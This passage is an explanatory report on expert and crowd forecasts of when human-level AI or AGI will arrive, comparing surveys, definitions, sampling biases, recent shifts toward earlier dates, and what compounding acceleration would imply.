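Experts have not always been so optimistic. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

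The pattern has also broken down since 2016. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the year by which researchers thought this had a 50% chance of happening:

| Year of survey | Date given | Years ahead |
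|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If researchers always put human-level AI 45 years away, the 2024 answer would have been 2069. Part of the large drop in 2023 may come from a change in participants, since AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people instead of about 700 and drew them from six publication venues instead of two. But the forecast date moved another five years earlier in 2024.

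### The current forecasts

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

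Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a much later date. The institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. It also questions superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the median expert in the spring 2026 survey expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The institute gives 2047 for superforecasters in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

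On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the "first general AI system". TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in 2020 the site's forecasters expected AGI to be about 50 years away. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a median estimate of 2034 in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

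| Forecaster | When | What must exist | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, answers exam questions and writes code | None | October 2032 |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 2034 |
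| AI Impacts survey, all tasks | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth specialists in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |
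| AI Impacts survey, all occupations | December 2024 | Machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2098 |

The institute's condition makes its dates earlier than they would otherwise be. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, so the median without the condition would be after 2050.

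Most of these forecasters are also very unsure. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2045.

### The same survey, 56 years apart

The forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. The AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher only has to do AI research, while AI Impacts asks about every task. Metaculus also has an easier question, about "weakly general AI". Its median forecast in July was August 2028, four years earlier than the median for the harder question.

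But wording can change the date even when the definitions seem equivalent. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts asks some participants about all tasks and the rest about all jobs. In 2024 the answers for jobs were 56 years later than those for tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. The date of 2042 is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a small change in the question might have produced a very different date.

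Some forecasts do not define human-level AI. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will judge whether it came true. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, another 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. The median answer was therefore within five years, though the sample was small.

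### Who answers

The people in these surveys are not a random sample of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median estimate was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on general AI and 2050 among highly cited AI scientists.

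The AI Impacts survey may have the opposite bias. Its researchers invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and only about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to, so the survey probably includes too few of the people who see the newest systems.

The overall forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Müller and Bostrom's median was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because nobody could choose a year before 2012 and some people chose years far in the future. AI Impacts asks each person for several year-probability pairs. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

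Forecasters who expect faster progress have been more accurate, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a good reason to suspect that the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 is too late. But a group that predicts 18 months of progress correctly may still be wrong about the last obstacles to human-level AI. Some optimists have already been wrong about AGI itself. TechBullion notes that Elon Musk first predicted it for 2025.

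### A forecast that moved out and back

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much a predicted date can depend on when it is made. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in *AI 2027* in which AGI arrives in 2027. They considered this the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By February 2026, the group judged that progress had been only about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

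In August 2026 the group moved its dates only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later the whole group had moved to 2027, mainly because METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at less than 4%.

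Other experts also brought their dates forward. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Quickly, There's No Time*) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting.

The large surveys predate all this. AI Impacts surveyed researchers 23 months before METR's report, and the Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey about six months before the report. The participants might give earlier dates now, but nobody knows how much earlier.

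### Does the acceleration compound?

The largest disagreement is about what happens next. Suppose human-level AI is 10 years away at the old rate of progress. If progress stays twice as fast as before, it will take five years. If the rate starts at twice the old one and then doubles every year, it will take a little over two:

| Distance at the old rate | At a steady double rate | If the rate keeps doubling every year |
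|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 25 years | 12.5 years | 3.3 years |

With compounding, a forecaster who thinks two and a half times as much progress remains gets a date only about a year later, rather than more than seven years later without it. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast, because self-improvement could fail for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

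The AI Futures Project's forecast does not depend entirely on compounding. Its forecasters used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
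| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Only the full model in this table includes further acceleration from automation. When Lifland and colleagues also required its runs to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later. The methods give similar results, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on recent evidence from one company. The staff estimates are especially weak, and Lifland and colleagues concede that they may be too optimistic. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI handles real research tasks, a superhuman AI researcher could take much longer to arrive.

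A deliberate slowdown would also delay it. The 2027 forecast assumes there won't be one, yet Lifland and colleagues argue for an industry-wide pause. If developers followed that advice and no superhuman AI researcher appeared by the forecast date, that would not make the forecast wrong.

### No forecast for evolution

None of these forecasts is specifically about reaching human-level AI by evolutionary search. Müller and Bostrom came closest by asking respondents which approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs. Respondents could choose several, and 29.0% chose evolutionary algorithms or systems. That tied for ninth among 17 options, behind others including cognitive science (47.9%), artificial neural networks (39.6%) and faster hardware (37.3%). Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave.

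At least in 2012 and 2013, a sizeable minority of the 170 respondents thought evolution could help, though not necessarily that it would be enough by itself. That survey took place before large language models existed. In the 2026 Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough. That breakthrough could be a different method, but not necessarily an evolutionary one.

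Forecasts of AGI by any route set an upper limit on the chance of reaching it by evolutionary search. If there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, the chance that evolutionary search will have produced it by then cannot exceed 40%, and it could be close to zero. An earlier forecast raises the limit without making evolutionary search more likely to succeed. The AI Futures Project extrapolated its date from models trained by gradient descent, so the date could be correct even if evolving such a machine would take centuries.
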